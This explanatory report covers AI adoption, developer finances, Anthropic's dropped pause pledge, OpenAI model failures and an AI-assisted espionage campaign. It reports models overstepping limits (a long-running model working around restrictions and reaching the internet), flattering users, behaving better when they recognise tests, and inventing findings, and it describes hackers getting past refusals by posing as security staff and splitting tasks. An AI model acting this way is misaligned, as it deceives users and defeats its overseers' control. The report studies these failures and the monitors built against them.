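Even when people use AI heavily, its impact may not grow in proportion to that use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when comparable tools were less common.

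Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can install).

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that follows the coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI's output and this work, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a person's time.

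A simplified version of their model has a single stage, with code *X* and human work *H* given equal weight. Both start at 1, and output is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *X* rises by 180% to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, output can't rise by more than 26%. If human work also doubles, the limit on output doubles, so at that point another reviewer helps much more than another coding agent.

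The number of new apps rose in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. They also couldn't observe software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit might be.

These results make OpenAI's sevenfold difference even harder to interpret. A developer who moves from the median to the 95th percentile might produce far more code without releasing much more software. AI can also slow people down. The National cites a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.

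### An estimate for computer and mathematical jobs

These figures give a rough estimate of how much work AI could take on immediately. By Anthropic's figures, AI could in theory speed up 94 of every 100 hours of work in computer and mathematical jobs. Observed use covers 33 of those hours, which leaves 61.

Some of the 61 hours involve work that AI doesn't do reliably enough. The Remote Labor Index gives a low estimate of the share it does reliably, 15.8%, and GDPval a high one, 70%. Some of the reliable work will be useful only after organisations change how they review and release it. In Demirer and colleagues' study, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so about a sixth of the extra activity led to extra releases. Suppose an employer could use the same share of the reliable work immediately and would have to reorganise to use the rest.

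| Part of the 61 hours | If 15.8% is reliable | If 70% is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Usable at once | 1.6 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Usable after reorganisation | 8.0 hours | 35.6 hours |
| Not reliable enough to use | 51.4 hours | 18.3 hours |

The starting figure of 61 hours is uncertain too. If a person worked alongside AI in all observed use, AI could already be involved in 66 hours, leaving 28. If people in these jobs used AI for only 5.7% of their time, the share found in the St. Louis research, about 88 hours would remain. Computer workers probably use it more than that, so 88 is a high estimate. The share usable at once would rise from 17% to 28% if we counted the 50% increase in projects instead of the 30% increase in releases.

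Across all these alternatives, 0.7 to 17 of the 100 hours are usable at once, 3 to 52 need reorganisation, and 8 to 74 involve work that AI doesn't do reliably enough. These are hours of work that AI could speed up, so the time saved would be smaller. If AI made 17 hours of work twice as fast, it would save 8.5 hours.

The calculation combines studies of different models and different kinds of work, so even this wide range could be wrong. It may also count some unreliability twice, because developers spend part of their reviewing time fixing AI's mistakes. That would make the estimate of how much is usable immediately too low. Using the Remote Labor Index probably has the same effect, since AI has done better at coding than at much of the design work in that index.

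In the narrow sense, an overhang exists only if capability could come into use faster than developers build more. Only the hours of work where AI could be used immediately meet that definition. They make up at most about a sixth of the work in the occupations where people use AI most, so far less could change in a few weeks than the 61-point gap suggests. The hours where work must first be reorganised support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary economic change will take time.

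The unreliable hours could become usable quickly, because that depends more on developers than on employers. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year without the freelancers' clients changing anything. If progress on other work is similar, each new model will add capability faster than firms can reorganise to use it. But the increase may be gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on text-based tasks. Their preliminary finding is that AI mostly improves continuously across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few.

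The estimate is also specific to employers, who usually need the work to be right the first time. Someone who can try repeatedly and ignore the failures needs much less reliability. If a model succeeds on 15.8% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 82%. A model that is too unreliable to be of much use to a hospital could therefore still be very useful to someone attacking the hospital.

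## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and the financial pressure on developers

Unused capability earns a developer nothing, but the developer still has to pay for the computing power behind it. If people adopt AI more slowly than a company planned, it may release models sooner or test them less to pay its bills. Slow adoption would then give researchers and governments less time than it seems to. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Some critics suspected financial pressure, but the company said it could not meet such commitments alone while its rivals kept developing AI.

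### Paying for computing power in advance

Building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to Fortune (2026), so AI developers have to decide how much computing power to buy long before they know their revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that if he bought $1 trillion of computing power and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He therefore bought less than he might need and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve every customer. He also accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending without understanding the risk.

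Amodei said that a company could be ruined if it expected revenue to grow tenfold in a year and it grew only fivefold. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion this year, expects $100 billion next year, and so signs contracts for $70 billion of computing power and plans to spend $20 billion on everything else. If revenue grows only fivefold, to $50 billion, the developer will be $40 billion short.

| | Plan (tenfold growth) | Outcome (fivefold growth) |
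|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Computing power under contract | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| Other costs | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Profit or loss | +$10 billion | −$40 billion |

The developer could ask investors for the missing $40 billion, but they have just seen it miss its target by half. It could cut its other costs, but it would still lose $20 billion even if it dismissed all its staff. Otherwise it has to raise revenue by 80%, perhaps by releasing its next model early or allowing uses it had refused. Cutting costs could also harm safety if the company dismissed its safety researchers first.

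The error grows with the length of the commitment. If a developer plans for revenue to grow by a factor of *G* each year and it grows by *g* instead, revenue after *n* years is (*g*/*G*)*ⁿ* times what the developer planned. With fivefold growth instead of tenfold, revenue is half the planned amount after one year and a quarter after two.

Fivefold growth would still be very fast adoption, but a company that planned for more can be in trouble, because the pressure comes from falling short of the plan. A company with modest plans can be comfortable even when adoption is slow, so we can't judge how much pressure a developer is under by the size of the adoption gap.

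Anthropic's real contracts work much like those in the example. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036 or pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Its customers mostly pay by usage, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest provide about a quarter of its revenue.

The need for revenue gives developers a reason to close the adoption gap themselves. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's product head, made closing the gap the company's goal for 2026. The economist Raghuram Rajan, writing in Mint, says that pressure for revenue led Anthropic to launch Ode, a joint venture that puts its engineers inside non-technology companies. People who worry about an overhang might welcome these efforts, because they bring existing capability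 into use without waiting for a sudden trigger. The danger is that the need for revenue also shortens the testing of new models.

### The two companies' accounts

Developers often quote annualised revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. In a fast-growing company, this is much higher than the year's actual revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks* (2026) reports that Amodei put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $9 billion to $10 billion, but the company's prospectus gives $4.59 billion. OpenAI claimed more than $20 billion in annual recurring revenue for 2025, according to Estrada's *There’s a ‘mismatch’ between AI’s abilities and the value companies are capturing* (2026), but the company's accounts show $13.07 billion.

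The writer Ed Zitron reported those accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI did not publish them. The fundraising figures for March and May are the least reliable in the table because they come from a secondary source, Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
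|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Operating costs, 2025 | $12.65 billion | $34 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.06 billion | $20.92 billion |
| Basis of the 2025 figures | Public share prospectus | Leaked audited accounts |
| Fundraising in 2026 | $65 billion in May; $107.3 billion in November | $122 billion in March |
| Share offering | On the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Confidential filing, with no offering planned for 2026 |

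Both companies spent more than $2.50 in 2025 for every dollar they earned. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculates that Anthropic's computing costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. OpenAI has no public accounts for 2026 to compare, because its draft filing is confidential. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a public offering in 2026.

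In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Quarterly figures are normally unaudited. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of this was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because its notes convert into shares and so became a larger liability as the company's value rose. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November, and they closed the first day of trading at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

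By 10 November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion was due within 12 months of the end of September, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The $70.7 billion is slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for a year at the third-quarter pace, about $68 billion.

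Anthropic is under much less immediate pressure than the developer in the example because it has large reserves. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November share sales brought in about $105 billion more. If its revenue never grew again, it would earn about $288 billion by the end of 2030. Together with its reserves, that would cover the $451.6 billion and leave about $17 billion a year for everything else. Its costs other than computing ran at about $16 billion a year in the first half of 2026. By this rough calculation, Anthropic could pay its bills for four years without any growth, but it would then have used up its reserves and still owe about $449 billion.

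### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards at each level. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

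The pledge had an exception, which the second version of the policy broadened. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

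Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, subject to the exception | No general commitment to pause |
| Protecting model weights from theft by governments | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | Make a case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level remote researcher | Pursue published goals once a model can compress two years of progress into one |
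| Reports | Mainly on individual models | Overall risk every three to six months, including some internal models |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the change mainly affects what it will do with more dangerous models. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining commitments. But outsiders could learn something about the internal-public gap from the new reports, because they cover internal models that Anthropic thinks add significant risk. Anthropic also publishes non-binding safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, so the public can see whether it meets them.

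Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they could help someone build a weapon, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Governments had also moved slowly on safety. Finally, Anthropic thought a single company might not be able to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. RAND had judged the strongest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

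Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to believe Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A LessWrong commenter on the same post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had replaced hard barriers to release with its own judgement of benefits and risks, though he preferred that it change the policy openly rather than break a promise later.

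Williams and Freund worry more that governments will lose a warning. A company that stopped work because a model was too dangerous could push governments to act, whereas a report that the risk is unacceptable would have less effect if the company released the model anyway. But they always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think the old policy gave it a reason not to admit reaching a threshold. If they are right, the pledge offered less protection than its supporters believed.

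### Rivals or investors

Anthropic and its staff blamed competition for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

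The evidence about investors is more circumstantial. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* contrasts this with 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and was worth about $4 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that, a week before the change, Amodei admitted the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure. But Anthropic raised money in February, May and November 2026, so almost any policy change that year would have fallen near a fundraising round.

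Investors also have little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. The founders got that majority only with the November offering, so it isn't evidence of how much influence investors had in February. Amazon's shares carry no votes, but Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. An investor can therefore reward expansion without a seat on the board.

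Competition and investors' demands are hard to separate because a strong rival can reduce revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to its weaker models and OpenAI's impressive Astra. In principle, an agreement to slow the whole industry would help distinguish the two pressures, because it would remove much of the fear of falling behind while leaving Anthropic owing Amazon the same amount. If Anthropic refused to slow down even when its rivals did, financial pressure would be a much more likely explanation.

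Anthropic says it will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a refusal to slow frontier development on its own. A company worried about rivals would make this conditional offer, but so might one worried about investors if it expected no agreement. Direct testimony indicates that rivals influenced the decision to drop the pledge, although it comes from people who may prefer that explanation. Public evidence can't show whether investors also influenced the decision, but records of how Anthropic's leaders discussed the policy might.

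### Revenue ahead of plan

Anthropic probably did not drop the pledge because it was short of revenue. It dropped the pledge in the middle of the first quarter of 2026, and Amodei said that revenue more than tripled that quarter. The company had not planned for that rate of growth, which would multiply revenue by about 80 over a year. Demand exceeded the computing power it had. Investors might still have expected even faster growth.

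When a company can't serve all its customers, it gains less by releasing a model just to attract more of them. It can still gain from a model that is cheaper to run or that customers will pay more for. Unexpected success can also lead a company to make larger spending commitments, which require more revenue a year or two later.

Growth had slowed by the third quarter, when revenue rose 47% from the quarter before. At that rate, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold in a year, close to the fivefold growth that Amodei had said could bankrupt a company that planned for tenfold. Yet Anthropic's operating loss was only about 3% of its revenue, which fits his claim that he had deliberately bought less computing power than the most optimistic forecast required. A developer can therefore reduce later pressure to release models by committing to buy less computing power, but it risks losing customers to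 rivals who bought more.

Developers also accepted costly delays in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training and OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused while it was preparing to sell shares. These decisions followed serious incidents. They suggest that a company will stop after something goes wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it will wait when a danger is still uncertain.

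On the day of the share offering, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his message: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The promise seems to go further than version 3.0, which contains no general commitment to pause. But the promise has no threshold or outside judge, so it would be difficult to prove that Anthropic had broken it.

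### If a developer ran out of money

Financial trouble could slow the development of new models. Rajan argues that if opposition to new data centres makes computing power scarce, investors will force developers to use less of it for research and more for earning money. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers and at least two thirds on training, research and internal use. If it moved some of that computing power to customers, capability would grow more slowly and adoption could catch up, although existing models might spread with less testing.

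The effect of a developer's outright failure would depend on its cause. If it failed because rivals had taken its customers, those rivals could rent the data centres it no longer paid for, and development might hardly slow. If it failed because adoption was disappointing across the industry, investors would probably fund fewer new data centres, and the whole industry would slow down. The existing chips would still work, though, and a glut of cheap computing power could lower the price of using AI. Existing capability could then come into wider use while work on new models was slowing.

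A rescue may be more likely than a liquidation. Zinner points out that several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders or lenders. If Anthropic failed, they would lose a customer and could also lose the money they had invested or lent. Amazon has an option to invest another $20 billion and also develops its own AI models. In return for saving Anthropic, it could demand much more influence than its non-voting shares now give it.

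A failed developer's models could also be sold. Its creditors would normally want the highest price for its assets, and the most valuable of these might be the weights of models it had judged too dangerous to release. A buyer would still have to obey laws such as California's SB 53, but it would not have to follow the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy unless the terms of the sale required it.

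## Two OpenAI model failures: what developers learn from use

Developers have a safety reason as well as a financial one to put models to use, because use exposes faults that tests miss. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. In 2026, the company paused internal use of an unreleased model that sometimes worked around its restrictions. OpenAI learned from both failures, although the public never had access to the second model.

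### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI periodically updated the personality of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. As with InstructGPT, it trained each update to produce answers that score highly, in this case on several measures called reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

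The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks, including fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

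The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If training has taught a model to tell users what they like to hear, their approval won't reveal the problem.

OpenAI released the update to all users on 24 and 25 April. CNN (2025) reported that users soon posted screenshots of the chatbot's over-the-top praise. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes the chatbot complimenting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

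OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, in five days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fault may also have started with an earlier update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes Sam Altman blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so the restored version may have had a milder form of the fault.

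OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when A/B results were good, and began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also changed how it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations like those of real users, then using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early live tests, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

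The live tests are the best evidence that OpenAI learned from the failure, because they used real conversations and compared GPT-5 with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had already corrected. But OpenAI measured the results itself, and a model trained to score well on one measure of sycophancy will probably do well on similar ones.

Users also still wanted a warmer model, and OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer by adding phrases such as "Good question". It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company hadn't explained how this praise differed from flattery.

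By October 2025, OpenAI had also created a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which it had studied in April but not yet included in its launch checks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

### The long-running model of 2026

The model in the later case can work by itself for very long periods, and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) says that during limited internal use the model sometimes worked around technical restrictions or acted without permission to finish a task. Earlier models usually stopped at such restrictions. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour.

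Checking one action at a time was not enough, because each step could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the combined result. In the same way, an employee could get around a $10,000 approval limit by making five payments of $9,000.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who can then inspect what the model has done and decide whether to let it continue.

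OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence about sycophancy. OpenAI reported on itself, gave no figures for how often the model misbehaved before or after the changes, and described no outside check. Press reports, such as The Indian Express's *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, relied on the company's account. The replay used cases OpenAI already knew about, and the model did not always attempt the same action again. A safeguard could therefore do well in the replay and still miss a new kind of failure.

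### The learning loop

OpenAI went through the same steps in both cases.

| Step | GPT-4o update | Long-running model |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Public release through ChatGPT | Limited use by employees |
| Observed failure | Excessive flattery and agreement | Working around restrictions to finish tasks |
| New test | Sycophancy in conversations like those of real users | Tests built from the incidents |
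| Changed training | A reward signal that penalises sycophancy | Practice at retaining instructions during long runs |
| Renewed use | GPT-5, August 2025 | Limited internal access, before 20 July 2026 |
| Evidence of improvement | 69% to 75% less sycophancy in early live tests | A small replay, with no published figures |

Some of these steps are much faster than others. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt within three days of the first release, but took 15 weeks to release GPT-5 with its new training. System prompts are easy to change, but OpenAI says they affect a model's answers less than training does. If a developer releases a new model every two or three months, it may release the next one before it has applied what it learned from the last one to training.

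### What wide use adds

OpenAI learned from the long-running model without releasing it, so a developer's need for feedback does not by itself require closing the gap between its internal and public models. Employees can find faults in a model while the developer can still limit its access and pause it. A separate argument for public release is that it may help people adapt, as supporters of GPT-2's staged release hoped.

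Developers do see more varied uses of a model when many people use it. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A developer would be unlikely to learn this from engineers who use an internal model mostly for coding.

It also exposes rare failures. If a failure has a probability *p* of occurring in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

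1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If a failure occurs in a small fraction *p* of conversations, a developer needs about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, that means 30 million conversations. If a developer's 5,000 employees each had 20 conversations a day with its internal model, they would reach that number in 300 days. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week with a public model, they would reach it in about ten hours.

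A failure may also affect only a few users. Altman said that a small percentage of people cannot keep a clear line between reality and role-play with a chatbot. An internal trial might include none of them.

However, wide use reveals rare failures only after they have happened to members of the public. That may be acceptable when a chatbot gives an irritating answer, but not when one failure could cause a disaster. Wide use also reveals a failure only if somebody notices it. Users recognised the extravagant praise immediately, but a subtle mistake in medical advice could pass unnoticed in millions of conversations.

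Outsiders can also examine a public model. CNN tested ChatGPT after the rollback, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reviewed the episode. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not run the right tests beforehand and publicly questioned whether it had fixed the chatbot. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the long-running model in this way, but a developer could give independent auditors access to an internal model without releasing it to everyone.

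### Testing a new model on old conversations

Conversations with an older public model can provide some of this variety before a new one is released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI researchers tried on GPT-5 models. They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next answer. Automated graders count how many answers contain each kind of fault to forecast how common that fault will be after release.

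The study used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of forbidden content that OpenAI's set of difficult prompts also covered, the new method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

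Its forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The largest error was for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched for information. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which developers may be able to fix.

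Williams and colleagues also used about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees to simulate internal use. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test was meant to predict, so another model simulated the results of the unreleased model's commands. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past results, a GPT-5.4 model could hardly distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

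This method further weakens the case for releasing a model just to get feedback, but it still depends on people having used an earlier one. It also can't show how people would use abilities that the earlier model lacked. If the adoption gap is large, the old conversations will contain few of the difficult tasks that people might give a new model once they trust it. A million conversations would also probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

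Outside auditors can use the method with public data, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data from OpenAI. Auditors would still need access to the unreleased model to generate its answers.

### When failures stay hidden

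A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. In the same study, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it often recognised the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones, so replay reduces this problem.

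Realistic tests don't help as much if a model behaves well only because it expects someone to check. Research that OpenAI published in March 2026 used tests from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research to study models that reason about how developers grade or monitor them. This reasoning became more common during training meant to improve the models' abilities. A model that reasons this way might behave well throughout a closely monitored trial but differently where it expects no monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that this would reduce what developers can learn from iterative deployment.

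Training can also hide a fault instead of removing it. In one test scenario, further training cut the share of answers with unwanted actions from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share with reasoning about grading or monitoring from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had learned not to write such reasoning down. Adler raised a similar concern about sycophancy, telling Goldman (2025) that a developer who trains a model not to flatter might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

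A made-up example shows how misleading the results could be. Suppose a model gives 1,000 flattering answers, of which a test detects 900. After training, the test detects only 90, an improvement of 90%. If training fixed the other 810, 190 flattering answers remain, made up of the 90 the test detects and the 100 it always missed. But if half of the 810 only became subtler, 595 remain, even though the test result is the same.

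Repeating the learning loop could make this worse. Developers turn the failures they notice into tests and train the next model to pass them, but this training doesn't target the failures they miss. OpenAI says it has become much more cautious about fitting models too closely to tests based on real use.

Some failures also appear only once a model is capable enough to cause them. Earlier OpenAI models gave up when they met a restriction, so developers who tested those models could have concluded that the restriction worked. The long-running model was persistent enough to find ways around it. In the extreme case, a deceptive AI would behave well until it had enough power, and its first visible failure could be a catastrophe.

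### Catching weaker versions first

Supporters of learning from use can reply that dangerous failures will usually appear first in weaker forms. A model that hides its intentions badly should arrive before one that hides them well, giving researchers a chance to study the problem and prepare. The long-running model fits this pattern, since it was capable enough to work around some restrictions, but OpenAI noticed and paused it.

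Other recent results give the reply some support. Models still write down some of their reasoning about grading and monitoring, so OpenAI can study this reasoning while it is visible. Reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the answers in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues also found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed the calculator fault before GPT-5.1's release. They tested for a single, fairly common fault after the fact, so the result is little evidence of whether the method would catch a rare or well-hidden one.

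An early warning helps only if developers understand it and can apply the lesson widely enough before a worse failure occurs. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

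In September, another OpenAI model reached the internet during training despite restrictions. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The alert came well within OpenAI's target, but the company lacked a reliable way to stop the run.

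## An AI-run espionage campaign: attackers and defenders adopt at different speeds

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The company detected the hackers about four months after Claude Code's general release. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2026 that defenders often have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, while attackers don't.

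### The campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. They targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful of them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and made the main decisions, such as whether to move from studying a network to breaking into it, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

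Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests. The hackers got around this by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless, much as the individual actions of OpenAI's long-running model could look acceptable. But the activity continued long enough for Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and contacted victims and the authorities.

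Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

### What outside experts doubted

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical traces that other organisations could look for, and said existing tools already detected the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports both objections and a reply from Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and said the company had shared the traces privately.

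Others questioned Anthropic's motives. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic also sells AI to defenders, and argued in its report on the campaign that they need it.

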